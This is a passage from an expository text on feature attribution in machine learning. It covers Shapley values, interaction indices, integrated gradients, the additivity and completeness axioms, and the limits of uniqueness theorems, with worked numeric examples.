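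Il Idrissi and colleagues explain that many other splits are also complete. Each group's dividend can be divided among its members in any nonnegative proportions that add up to one. "Very" could get the whole 6, on the grounds that it only strengthens other words, or "good" could get it, on the grounds that without it "very" would have nothing to strengthen.

| Who gets the joint effect of 6 | "good" | "very" | Total |
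|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally (Shapley value) | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| "very" | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| "good" | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Completeness requires the 6 to be assigned to the inputs, and the other three axioms then require it to be split equally. But none of the four axioms describes anything in the program that corresponds to an equal split. Il Idrissi and colleagues say it is unclear how to interpret the Shapley value in these terms, and suggest designing other weights for particular purposes.

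Two well-regarded complete methods can disagree about a joint effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), where the output is 1. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives it the whole 1. In the baseline game, neither input produces anything by itself, so each gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues think it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. The first fits the fact that a small increase in x₁ raises the output while a small increase in x₂ doesn't, and the second fits the fact that setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero.

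### Reporting joint effects separately

Once a method has split joint effects among the inputs, a reader cannot recover them from the attributions. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that a reader cannot tell from individual Shapley values whether a model has separate effects or complicated interactions. For example, a second program that scores reviews by adding 5 for "good" and 3 for "very" has the same attributions for "very good" as the first program. But deleting "very" lowers the score by 3 in the second program and by 6 in the first.

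An input can even get zero because its effects cancel out. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) uses a line from a film review, "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", to show why the words need to be considered together. Suppose a toy program scores "heartwarming" 4, "not" 0, and "not heartwarming" −4. The joint effect is −8 and each word gets half of it, so "heartwarming" gets 4 − 4 = 0 and "not" gets 0 − 4 = −4. But adding "heartwarming" always changes the score, by 4 without "not" and by −4 with it.

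The obvious remedy is to list joint effects separately. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which give a number to every group of up to n inputs. At n = 1 these are the ordinary Shapley values, and when n equals the number of inputs they are the Harsanyi dividends. The numbers add up to the whole output for every n, so this remedy preserves completeness and drops only the requirement that each part belong to a single input.

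Kumar and colleagues argue against additive splitting with the example of a beetle species that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. One beetle lives at that temperature and has both mutations. People prefer to explain its longer wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise.

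| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Mutation 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Mutation 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Temperature and mutation 1 | – | 1/2 | 1 |
| Temperature and mutation 2 | – | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both mutations | – | −1/2 | 0 |
| All three | – | – | −1 |

The ordinary Shapley values rank temperature first, so they conflict with people's preference less than Kumar and colleagues suggest. But they don't show that either mutation would have been enough. The last column shows that each mutation produces long wings when combined with the temperature, and its −1 corrects for counting the same wings twice. The middle column misleadingly gives 1/6 to each factor alone, although none has any effect alone. It has no entry for the joint effect of all three factors, so the method spreads that effect over the smaller groups.

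A generalized additive model is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values recover such a sum exactly if no function in it involves more than n inputs, provided that the features are uncorrelated or the game breaks their correlations. Ordinary Shapley values are therefore accurate for models without interactions, even nonlinear ones. In a test on travel data, KernelSHAP's values for one feature lay almost exactly on the curve that such a model had learned.

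With a smaller n, the result also depends on the choice of formula. In the beetle example, the Shapley Taylor index, another measure of interactions, assigns zero to each of the three single factors and 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 to the three pairs. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) applies this index to pairs of inputs in language models, because measuring exactly everything the Shapley values leave out would take too much computation.

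The longer lists are also hard to read. A text of 20 tokens has 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, and an image of 10,000 pixels has almost 50 million pairs. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) speeds up the computation of n-Shapley values in some cases, but the lists remain just as long. According to the blogger Jessica, von Luxburg concluded pessimistically in a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the guarantees cover simple models that hardly need explaining, while a deep network has so many interactions that the ordinary Shapley values average over billions of them.

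Joint effects of many inputs are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested their method on checkerboard functions, whose output depends on several inputs only in combination. With enough samples, they could measure a joint effect of three inputs precisely. They could detect a joint effect of seven, but not measure it precisely with any reasonable number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates showed nonexistent effects of smaller groups of inputs.

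A model can be easy to explain even when its inputs interact strongly. Bordt and von Luxburg found very high levels of interaction in a classifier that labels each case by looking up the most similar known cases. People can understand its decision by looking at those cases, without a list of effects.

A simpler compromise is to keep the short list and attach a warning. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) treat Shapley values as an additive approximation to the game and calculate what the approximation leaves out. A large residual is a sign that the list is unreliable, but it doesn't show which inputs act together.

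### Completeness and constant slopes

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that completeness conflicts with another reasonable demand, even when no inputs interact near the point in question. Their result covers networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative number and leave a positive number unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and, within each region, computes a linear function, w₁x₁ + … + w_Dx_D + b, where D is the number of inputs, the w's are weights and b is a constant called the bias.

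The other requirement, weak dependence, is that all inputs in a region get the same attributions, which may depend only on the region's weights and bias. The model applies the same formula to all of these inputs, which is the reason for the requirement. Weak dependence would conflict with completeness if completeness meant that the attributions must add up to the output, because the output varies within a region and the attributions do not. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore use a looser definition, in which attributions are complete if some fixed formula can recover the output from the attributions and the input together.

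In the proof, a region has D + 1 parameters but the list of attributions has only D numbers, so two different linear functions must share a list. With one input, for example, the list might contain only the slope, which is 2 for both 2x + 1 and 2x + 5. At x = 1 the outputs are 3 and 7, and no formula can produce both from the same slope and the same input. Srinivas and Fleuret don't state it, but the proof also requires the list to vary continuously with the parameters. Otherwise, one number in the list could encode both a weight and the bias by interleaving their digits, though that wouldn't help a reader.

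A similar argument applies to differences from a baseline. The conflict disappears if the network has no biases, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region, but both cases are uncommon.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so it must violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a baseline of (0, 0) and a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1.

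| Input | Output | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 | 6 |

At all three points the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but the attributions favour x₂ at the first point and x₁ at the last. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive. The attributions make sense as an account of how the output rose from zero, since x₂ had more influence at the start of the path, but they are a poor guide to which input to change now.

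Srinivas and Fleuret escape the conflict by giving attributions to the biases as well. For a ReLU network, the output is exactly

f(x) = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ) xᵢ + Σ (∂f/∂bⱼ) bⱼ

where the second sum runs over all the biases in the network. The slopes and the bias terms are constant within each region, and together with the input they give the whole output without a baseline.

This changes which attributions are acceptable for the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. A network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2, Srinivas and Fleuret's method assigns the whole output to the first 1 in this formula and nothing to x. Sundararajan and colleagues rejected the plain gradient because it gave x zero here, while Srinivas and Fleuret accept the zero because a small change to x would have no effect. Their method's attributions also depend on how the network computes the function. If a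 network computes it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) instead, the method assigns the whole output to the −1 inside the second ReLU.

A user who wants a heat map still has to merge the bias terms with the pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret do this by adding maps from different layers, and they acknowledge that the merged map can't satisfy both requirements.

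## Additivity and the sum of two models

Game theorists doubted additivity more than the other axioms, and the bookkeeping argument for it relied on towns that could lose money. For neural networks, the axiom concerns adding the outputs of two models.

### Averaging models

An ensemble averages the outputs of several models into one prediction, as a random forest does with decision trees. Suppose a lender averages two credit models. For one applicant, the first model's attributions are 20 for income and 10 for savings, and the second's are 4 and 30. By additivity, the ensemble's attributions are the averages, 12 and 20. No other answer seems plausible, since the ensemble only averages the two scores. This fits Sundararajan and Najmi's view that attribution forces a function into linear form and should keep any linear structure the function already has.

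Sundararajan and Najmi report that the conditional game fails this test. For the rare row in their small data table, where x and y are both 5, y gets 22.5 when the model is y², 0 when it is x, and 13.25 when it is y² + x. But these games have different players, because the first leaves out x and the second leaves out y. If both inputs are players in every game, y gets 11.25, 2 and 13.25, and the first two add up to the third. Sundararajan and Najmi also found large failures in an ensemble of two small trees. Such failures could not happen if every game used the same players and data, because averaging over data preserves sums.

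The axiom also applies to parts that no model computes. For instance, x₁·x₂ equals (x₁ + x₂)²/4 minus (x₁ − x₂)²/4. With a baseline of zero and an input of (2, 3), the baseline Shapley values for x₁ and x₂ are 2.5 and 3.75 in (x₁ + x₂)²/4, and −0.5 and 0.75 in (x₁ − x₂)²/4. Subtracting gives 3 and 3, the same values as for x₁·x₂.

Implementation invariance gives a reason to require additivity even when the parts of a function are invented. Somebody could build an ensemble that averages any two functions, and a single network could compute the same output. If the ensemble and the network must get the same attributions, and an ensemble's attributions must always be the average of its members', then additivity has to hold for every way of splitting a function. This is better than the bookkeeping argument because it doesn't depend on anyone losing money, but it works only on the scale on which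 the ensemble averages its members' outputs.

### The scale of the output

For the earlier function f = x₁·x₂, with baseline (1, 1) and input (2, 8), someone could explain either the output or its base-2 logarithm.

| | f | log₂ f |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input present | 1 | 0 |
| Only x₁ present | 2 | 1 |
| Only x₂ present | 8 | 3 |
| Both present | 16 | 4 |
| *Baseline Shapley value of x₁* | 4.5 (30%) | 1 (25%) |
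| *Baseline Shapley value of x₂* | 10.5 (70%) | 3 (75%) |

Each list satisfies all four axioms for its own game. The inputs have a joint effect of 7 on the first scale and none on the second. Symmetry and dummy can't help us choose between the lists, because taking logarithms doesn't change which inputs are interchangeable or which have no effect. Additivity can't help either, because adding the logarithms of two outputs corresponds to multiplying the outputs, so "sum" means something different on each scale.

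This problem often arises with classifiers. Many of them first compute a logit, which for two classes is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), and then convert it into a probability p. Suppose a word raises one model's log-odds from 0 to 4 and leaves another model's at 0. The first model's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.98, and the second's stays at 0.50.

| | Log-odds with the word | Probability with the word | Rise in probability |
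|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Second model | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ensemble that averages log-odds | 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble that averages probabilities | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

If the ensemble averages the two models' log-odds, their attributions in log-odds also average correctly, with 4 and 0 giving 2. Their attributions in probabilities do not. These are 0.48 and 0, which average 0.24, but the ensemble's probability rises by 0.38.

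Engineers use both kinds of ensemble and choose between them for practical reasons. *HEDGE* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated images that averages the logits of five models, because converting to probabilities first can hide how much the models disagree. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports tests in which averaging logits gave higher accuracy than averaging probabilities for every ensemble size from two to eight.

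The same choice arises within a single model whenever the value function averages over absent inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers a case where, given the inputs that are present, the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average of the log-odds is 2, but the log-odds of the average probability are 1.05, so the same model and data produce two different conditional games.

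Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that the scale can also decide whether a feature seems to matter at all. They study models that add up their inputs and convert the sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Suppose the sum is 1 + x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are independent and average zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The bank approves anyone whose sum is at least zero. For an applicant who is exactly average on both inputs, their formulas give these Shapley values, with the normal curve used for the conversion:

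| What the attribution explains | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | 0 | 0 |
| The probability | 0.135 | 0.048 |
| The decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) | 0.239 | 0.089 |

The probability curve flattens towards the top, so for a typical applicant a bad value lowers the probability more than an equally good value raises it. Learning that the applicant is average rules out the bad values, so the expected probability goes up. Kumar and Chandran also found cases where the most important feature differs between scales. Attributions for the decision can jump when an applicant near the cut-off changes only slightly.

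The structure of some models suggests which output scale to explain. A naive Bayes classifier treats its inputs as independent evidence and adds one term per input to the log-odds. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that, for two classes and a suitable reference distribution, these terms differ from the Shapley values only by a fixed shift, so explaining the log-odds means reporting the terms the model adds. By contrast, Matthews and Hartman (2021), in *mSHAP*, explain insurance models that multiply the outputs of two parts. Additivity provides no rule for combining the attributions of the two parts, so they had to devise one.

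Other models may not be close to additive on any scale. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) studies decision models whose top probability often exceeds 0.95. Because such high probabilities compress the attributions, the paper explains the log-odds instead. Even then, the best additive approximation accounted for a median of only 33 percent of the variation in the log-odds on one language test.

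*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) measures how important each feature is to a model overall, and uses a program to search for the scale on which the features' values are added. If one feature is worth 3 alone, another is worth 4, and both together are worth 5, the values don't add up, but their squares do, since 9 + 16 = 25. The program looks for an increasing transformation that brings the values of all the subsets as close as possible to such sums. The paper presents this as repairing a violated assumption of the Shapley framework, that a group's value is the sum of its members' contributions. The additivity axiom doesn't assume this, because it concerns the sum of two games, and the players within each game may interact in any way.

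### Rules without additivity

Kumar and colleagues use the equal-shares rule to show what would be lost without the additivity axiom. The rule gives unused inputs zero, splits the total equally among the rest and satisfies the other three axioms. If a model computes 100x₁ + x₂ and both inputs rise from 0 to 1, the rule assigns 50.5 to each, which is useless to anyone who wants to know which input matters more. Kumar and colleagues conclude that additivity seems necessary for saying anything meaningful about an additive model.

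They then use the example to criticize the Shapley value, which they consider just as uninformative for a product of independent inputs that average zero, because every input gets the same share. The comparison is fair if the aim is to find the change that would move the prediction most. But the two failures differ, because the linear model has an obvious answer that the equal-shares rule misses, while nobody agrees on how to divide a product.

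A weaker condition than additivity is enough for the linear case. Under this condition, an input that always adds the same amount, whatever else is present, gets that amount, and the other inputs' shares stay as they would be without it. This gives 100 and 1. The condition also implies the dummy axiom. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constructs several rules that satisfy this condition and symmetry but are not additive.

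Their construction gives "forced linearization" a precise meaning. One can approximate a game by giving each player a fixed number and estimating the value of a subset as the sum of its members' numbers. The Shapley value is the approximation that satisfies completeness and minimises

Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²

where the first sum runs over all subsets except the empty and the full one, the second runs over the members of S, and w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]. Here s is the size of S, and C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size.

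The result is additive because the distances are squared. The number that minimises the sum of squared distances to a set of values is their mean, and the mean of the sum of two lists is the sum of their means. Minimising the largest distance instead gives the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, which is not additive. For example, the lists 0, 0, 6 and 6, 0, 0 both have a mean of 2 and a midpoint of 3. Their sum, 6, 0, 6, has a mean of 4, but its midpoint is 3 rather than 6.

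Li and colleagues replace the squared error with other powers of the error, or minimise the largest error. They prove that with three or more players these rules are linear only if the power is 2. Yet all of them reproduce a linear function exactly. Wanting to keep existing linear structure is therefore a reason to approximate well, but not a reason to use squared errors, and without squared errors the argument doesn't lead to additivity.

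### Different games with the same attributions

Li and colleagues begin their argument against linearity by noting that, for a text of 20 tokens, the Shapley value reduces more than a million subset values to 20 numbers, so many very different games must have the same Shapley values. Consider a program that outputs 1 if exactly one of three words is present and 0 otherwise. If the words are added one at a time, the first raises the output by 1, the second lowers it by 1, and the third leaves it unchanged. Averaged over all orders, each word's contribution is zero, and this average is its Shapley value. By linearity, adding this program to any model leaves all the attributions unchanged, even though the model's behaviour may change considerably.

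Li and colleagues study how this affects rankings. They add players one at a time, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and sum the values reached after each addition, so a good ranking raises the value early. They prove that with three or more players, the possible orders fall into at least two classes, and that any game can be altered so that only orders in a chosen class are best, without changing any Shapley value.

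They also used random search to find two four-player games. Ranking the players by Shapley value gives the best possible order in each game, but the worst possible order in the sum of the two games.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Order | Score of this order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | −5 | −3.67 | −0.33 | 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 (best) |
| Second game | 5.25 | 0.42 | −2.42 | −3.25 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 (best) |
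| Sum of the games | 0.25 | −3.25 | −2.75 | −1.25 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | −30 (worst) |

For the sum, the order 4, 2, 1, 3 would have scored 0. The example shows that combining good rankings of two games doesn't necessarily produce a good ranking of their sum. Linearity may not be to blame for the lost information, since any rule that condenses a million values into 20 numbers discards a great deal.

A game in one of the paper's proofs illustrates this. Player 1 is worth 4 alone, and players 2 and 3 are worth 3 each. Players 2 and 3 together are worth 4, and so are all three together. Player 1 with either of the others is worth t. The rule that minimises the largest error gives the players 2, 1 and 1 respectively for every t from 3 to 5, but the Shapley values change from 1.33 each at t = 3 to 2, 1 and 1 at t = 5.

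The experiments give the non-linear rules better support. Li and colleagues trained a small ensemble of decision trees on each of 12 datasets and ranked the features for 100 predictions per dataset. They compared six non-linear rules with eleven linear ones, including the Shapley value. A non-linear rule had the best average score on 10 of the 12 datasets. The margin was large on a letter-recognition dataset (2.59 against 1.85) but tiny on a credit dataset (3.38 against 3.37), and no single rule scored best on every dataset.

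However, five of the six non-linear rules also give up completeness. The exception is the egalitarian least core, which is related to cost-sharing methods designed to leave no group with a reason to withdraw. It beat all the linear rules on only five of the 12 datasets. So the results suggest that dropping additivity and completeness together can help when the aim is a ranking, but they provide less evidence about dropping additivity alone.

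### Models with several outputs

Additivity also limits how a method can explain several outputs at once. The value of a subset is then a list of numbers, one per output, and the axioms apply to whole lists. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* proves that the only method satisfying all four axioms is to compute ordinary Shapley values for each output separately, so the attributions for one output can never depend on another.

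Suppose two inputs do nothing alone, but together raise an image classifier's score for "cat" by 6 and lower its score for "dog" by 2. The inputs are interchangeable, so each gets half of both changes, 3 for "cat" and −1 for "dog." The 3 does not depend on the score for "dog." Additivity lets us treat every game as a sum of pieces like this one, in which some inputs are interchangeable and the rest are dummies, so the attributions for one output never depend on another output.

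The outline of the published proof bases the central step on the other three axioms, but they aren't enough. With two inputs, a method could multiply their joint effect on "cat" by the difference between their separate effects on "cat", then add the product to the first input's attribution for "dog" and subtract it from the second's. The product is zero if either input is a dummy or if the two are interchangeable, and it cancels out of the total. This method violates only additivity, yet its attributions for "dog" depend on the model's output for "cat".

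The paper calls the role of additivity "particularly structural" and presents the theorem as conditional on ordinary addition. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) uses a different kind of addition, which the theorem doesn't rule out. This addition multiplies probabilities class by class and rescales them to add up to 1, so each input's contribution is a set of probabilities in which all the classes are linked.

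In an experiment accompanying the theorem, one network predicted age, sex and a metabolic risk score from the blood and clinical measurements of 15,931 people, and three other networks each predicted one of these. The feature importance rankings for the first network were similar to those for the other three, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.95. The theorem holds for any data, so this agreement can't test it. The agreement reflects linearity, which guarantees that two models with similar values for every subset have similar Shapley values.

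Keeping outputs separate also helps readers compare classes. To explain why the classifier favours "cat" over "dog", they can subtract the two attributions, which gives 3 − (−1) = 4 for each input. The explanations for "cat" over "fox" and "fox" over "dog" then add up to the one for "cat" over "dog". Without additivity, these three explanations could contradict each other.

### Changes add up, but choices do not

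Additivity makes sense for explanations if an attribution is meant to measure changes in the output. If deleting a word lowers one model's score by 6 and another's by 2, it lowers the average of the two scores by 4, however the models work. Any weighted average of such changes is also additive, as long as the weights are fixed. The Shapley value is one such average, but so is the effect of deleting a single word from the full text, so this is no reason to prefer Shapley's weights.

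For other questions, the answer for the sum of two models need not be the sum of the answers for each model. Examples include which order of including the inputs is best, as the four-player games show, and which is the smallest set of inputs sufficient for approval. For these questions, additivity makes the calculation easier and lets mathematicians reduce every game to simpler ones that the symmetry and dummy axioms can solve, but assuming it is no reason to trust the answer. Average changes in the output, on a scale chosen for good reasons, are already additive, so someone who wants them doesn't have to assume additivity.

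## What the uniqueness theorems establish

Many averages of changes are additive, but only one of them also satisfies completeness, symmetry and dummy. Shapley proved this in 1953, and people who use Shapley values often justify their choice with this result. They argue that because the axioms are desirable and only one method satisfies them, that method gives the right explanation. People have defended integrated gradients in a similar way since 2017.

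A uniqueness theorem, like the axioms, takes the players, the baseline and the value function as given. It also applies only to a class of methods that someone has to choose.

### One value per game

Shapley proved the theorem by breaking a game into simple parts, as in the "very good" example. Three of the axioms determine the shares in each part, and the fourth, additivity, requires each player's share in the whole game to be the sum of that player's shares in the parts.

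The uniqueness theorems apply only after someone has chosen the game. Sundararajan and Najmi list published methods that compute Shapley values of different games for the same purpose, including one that retrains the model on every subset of the features. They argue that the results differ enough to render "the uniqueness result meaningless".

Suppose a model computes x₁·x₂ from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. The prediction to explain is the one for (1, 1).

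| What replaces an absent input | Total to divide | Share of each input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0.5 |
| Its value in a random row, the same row for both inputs | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Its value in a random row, a separate row for each input | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Each pair of shares is the only one that meets the four axioms for its game. The theorem determines how to combine the values once the game is fixed, so "meaningless" is a little too strong. But it gives no reason to prefer one of these games over another, and even their totals differ.

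Lundberg and Lee's theorem has a different problem, even within a single game. They claimed that local accuracy, missingness and consistency single out the Shapley value, making symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a method that always introduces the inputs in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and credits each with the resulting change in output. Take the model x₁·x₂·x₃ with all three inputs at 1, and data in which they are almost always 0. The third input then gets practically the whole output, while the Shapley value gives each input a third. The fixed-order method still meets all three conditions. It satisfies consistency, for instance, because an input's share is one of its marginal contributions, so it can't fall if none of them falls.

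The axioms must therefore include symmetry again, because without it the theorem can't exclude a fixed order. Frye and colleagues had reason to favour some orders over others when one feature was known to cause another, and restoring symmetry would rule out the method they wanted.

### Inputs with values in between

Shapley's theorem covers players that are either in or out, but a pixel can have any brightness between black and its actual value. Integrated gradients uses the model's outputs at those intermediate values. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods meet all four axioms for continuous inputs. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both meet them, and so does any weighted average of the two.

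The earlier example (x₁ + x₂)³, with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), shows where the freedom comes from. Expanding the cube gives four terms, and additivity allows a method to divide each term separately. Each entry in the last two columns gives the share of x₁ first, then the share of x₂.

| Part | Value | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁³ | 125 | 125 and 0 | 125 and 0 |
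| 3x₁²x₂ | 75 | 50 and 25 | 37.5 and 37.5 |
| 3x₁x₂² | 15 | 5 and 10 | 7.5 and 7.5 |
| x₂³ | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| *Total* | 216 | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley agree on the first and last parts, where one input is a dummy. In x₁²x₂, swapping the inputs changes the function, so the symmetry axiom for continuous inputs doesn't apply. Integrated gradients gives x₁ two thirds of this part because x₁ appears as a factor twice and x₂ once. Baseline Shapley splits it equally because it uses only the outputs with each input fully on or off, and neither input alone produces anything. Shapley's theorem leads to baseline Shapley if a method may use only those on-off outputs, but that restriction is a choice.

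In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) discuss the function x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, where both inputs are 2 and the baseline is zero. They consider an equal split between the inputs naive. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a hundred times as much as x₂, which they say "appears equitable". This is again a judgement about fairness, whereas setting either input to zero has the same effect on the output, reducing it to zero.

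The methods differ even more on the minimum of two inputs. For min(x₁, x₂) with the same baseline and input, integrated gradients again credits only the smaller input, giving 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, while baseline Shapley gives 0.5 to each. The preprint by Sundararajan and Najmi gives 2.5 and −1.5 for baseline Shapley, but direct calculation doesn't support these figures. They are the Shapley values of a different game, in which an absent input is left out of the minimum instead of being set to zero, so that x₁ alone is worth 5.

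Sundararajan and colleagues thought the choice between such answers was partly subjective. They avoid it in their 2017 uniqueness theorem by considering only methods that follow a single path from baseline to input. This excludes baseline Shapley, which averages over many paths, one for each order of switching the inputs on. They also object that baseline Shapley takes far more computation, which is a good reason to use integrated gradients on a large image but not evidence that integrated gradients gives a truer answer.

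### The axioms that decide

Since the four axioms leave both methods standing, a uniqueness theorem for continuous inputs needs at least one more. Sundararajan and Najmi use two.

- Proportionality: if the baseline is zero and the function depends only on the sum of the inputs, the attributions are proportional to the input values.
- Demand monotonicity: if the function never falls as xᵢ rises, then raising xᵢ with the other inputs unchanged never lowers the attribution of xᵢ.

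Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the four axioms, independence from units, and proportionality. If demand monotonicity replaces proportionality, the only such method is baseline Shapley. The printed corollaries omit completeness, but uniqueness requires it, because doubling every attribution would still satisfy all the other conditions.

Each method fails the other's axiom. For the cube, proportionality requires attributions in a ratio of 5 to 1, but baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. For the minimum, if x₂ stays at 1 and x₁ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the output rises from 0.9 to 1, but the integrated gradients attribution of x₁ drops from 0.9 to 0 because x₂ has become the smaller input.

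*Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995), the source of both conditions, shows that no cost-sharing method that meets additivity and dummy can satisfy both. The choice of method therefore still rests with whoever picks the last axiom.

The axioms make economic sense. If several customers order the same good and the cost depends only on the total quantity, each unit should have the same price. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare this to investors who receive returns in proportion to the money they put in, but admit that proportionality seems at first glance to fit cost sharing better than attribution. Demand monotonicity prevents customers from paying less by ordering more, which would give them a reason to order goods they don't need.

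Proportionality also has an advantage in explanations. Many simple classifiers multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. With a zero baseline, proportionality and independence from units together ensure that each input's percentage of the total is the same for the log-odds as for the probability, whereas in other examples the choice of scale changed the percentages.

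However, this reason covers only functions of a weighted sum, and the theorem uses additivity to extend the result to everything else. For example, x₁²x₂ can be written as

[ (x₁ + x₂)³ − (x₁ − x₂)³ − 2x₂³ ] / 6

At (5, 1), proportionality gives x₁ 180 and x₂ 36 for the first cube and, after a change of sign in x₂, 80 and −16 for the second. The last term gives 0 and 2. Additivity then requires shares of 16.7 and 8.3 for x₁²x₂, the two-to-one split in the table. But x₁²x₂ isn't a function of any single weighted sum of the inputs, and a program can compute it without computing either cube. Anyone who doubts that additivity should apply to parts introduced only for the derivation has no reason to accept the split.

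Demand monotonicity has its own justification, which is that violating it can mislead readers. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that when the conditional game violates it, a reader may wrongly conclude that the output falls as the input rises. Integrated gradients could mislead readers in the same way when applied to the minimum function.

Sundararajan and Najmi also mention an advantage of integrated gradients that is unrelated to shares. With a black baseline, the straight line passes through dimmer versions of the photograph, whereas baseline Shapley feeds the network mixtures of black and original pixels, which are probably less realistic. Researchers can test how a network handles either kind of image, so this is a better reason than the appeal to investors.

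### Repairing the argument for integrated gradients

The 2017 argument by Sundararajan and colleagues rests on two claims, both false as stated. The first is that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. A path method moves from a baseline to the input along some route and credits each feature with the changes in output caused by changing that feature. The second claim is that integrated gradients, which uses a straight path, is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

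The first uniqueness claim relied on a theorem about cost functions that never decrease and cost shares that are never negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that without those restrictions the axioms also allow paths that double back. For example, if f = x₁·x₂ and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1), the first input gets 1 and the second gets −1, although the second input is zero at both ends and the output is unchanged. They exclude such paths with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input. The theorem that reduces attribution to cost sharing also needs this axiom, because a method that reports every change with the wrong sign can still be linear and independent of units.

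The second claim fails because symmetry applies only when inputs have equal values and equal baselines. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, construct a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others. They regard their example as artificial and would keep the straight line because it is the simplest choice.

A more natural example from economics is serial cost sharing, the third method in Friedman and Moulin. It raises all demands at the same pace and stops each one when it reaches its target. For the cube, both inputs rise to 1 and each gets half of the first 8 of the output. Then x₁ rises alone to 5, which makes the shares 212 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The method depends on the units of the inputs, which is a serious fault if they are age and income but matters less for greyscale pixels, which all have the same unit.

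Lundstrom and Razaviyayn corrected the theory and gave several sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients. One set combines symmetry with independence from units, and covers methods that follow a single path without doubling back. Another uses proportionality. A third prescribes how to divide products of powers, such as x₁²x₂, and requires the results to carry over to functions that such products approximate.

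The remaining set uses symmetric monotonicity. If, everywhere between the baseline and the input, one model is at least as sensitive to input i as another model is to input j, then i must receive at least as much attribution per unit of change in the first model as j receives in the second. Young (1985) introduced the condition in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation* to reward managers for efficiency, so that a product whose marginal cost falls everywhere is charged less per unit. That rationale doesn't apply to pixels, but the condition also links attributions to the model's sensitivity, which makes it more relevant to explanation than most of the other conditions.

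Sarpong and Commey think that the agreement between these results strengthens the case for integrated gradients, though the case still depends on assumptions. They also say that each result fixes the path in advance, but this is wrong for most of the results, which prove that the path must be a straight line. Even so, the agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent measurements would be, because the sets of axioms partly state the same preference in different ways. For example, the cube is equally sensitive to x₁ and x₂ at every point, so symmetric monotonicity requires equal attributions per unit, as does proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method, and expect that properties suited to other contexts would exclude integrated gradients.

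### Choosing the path

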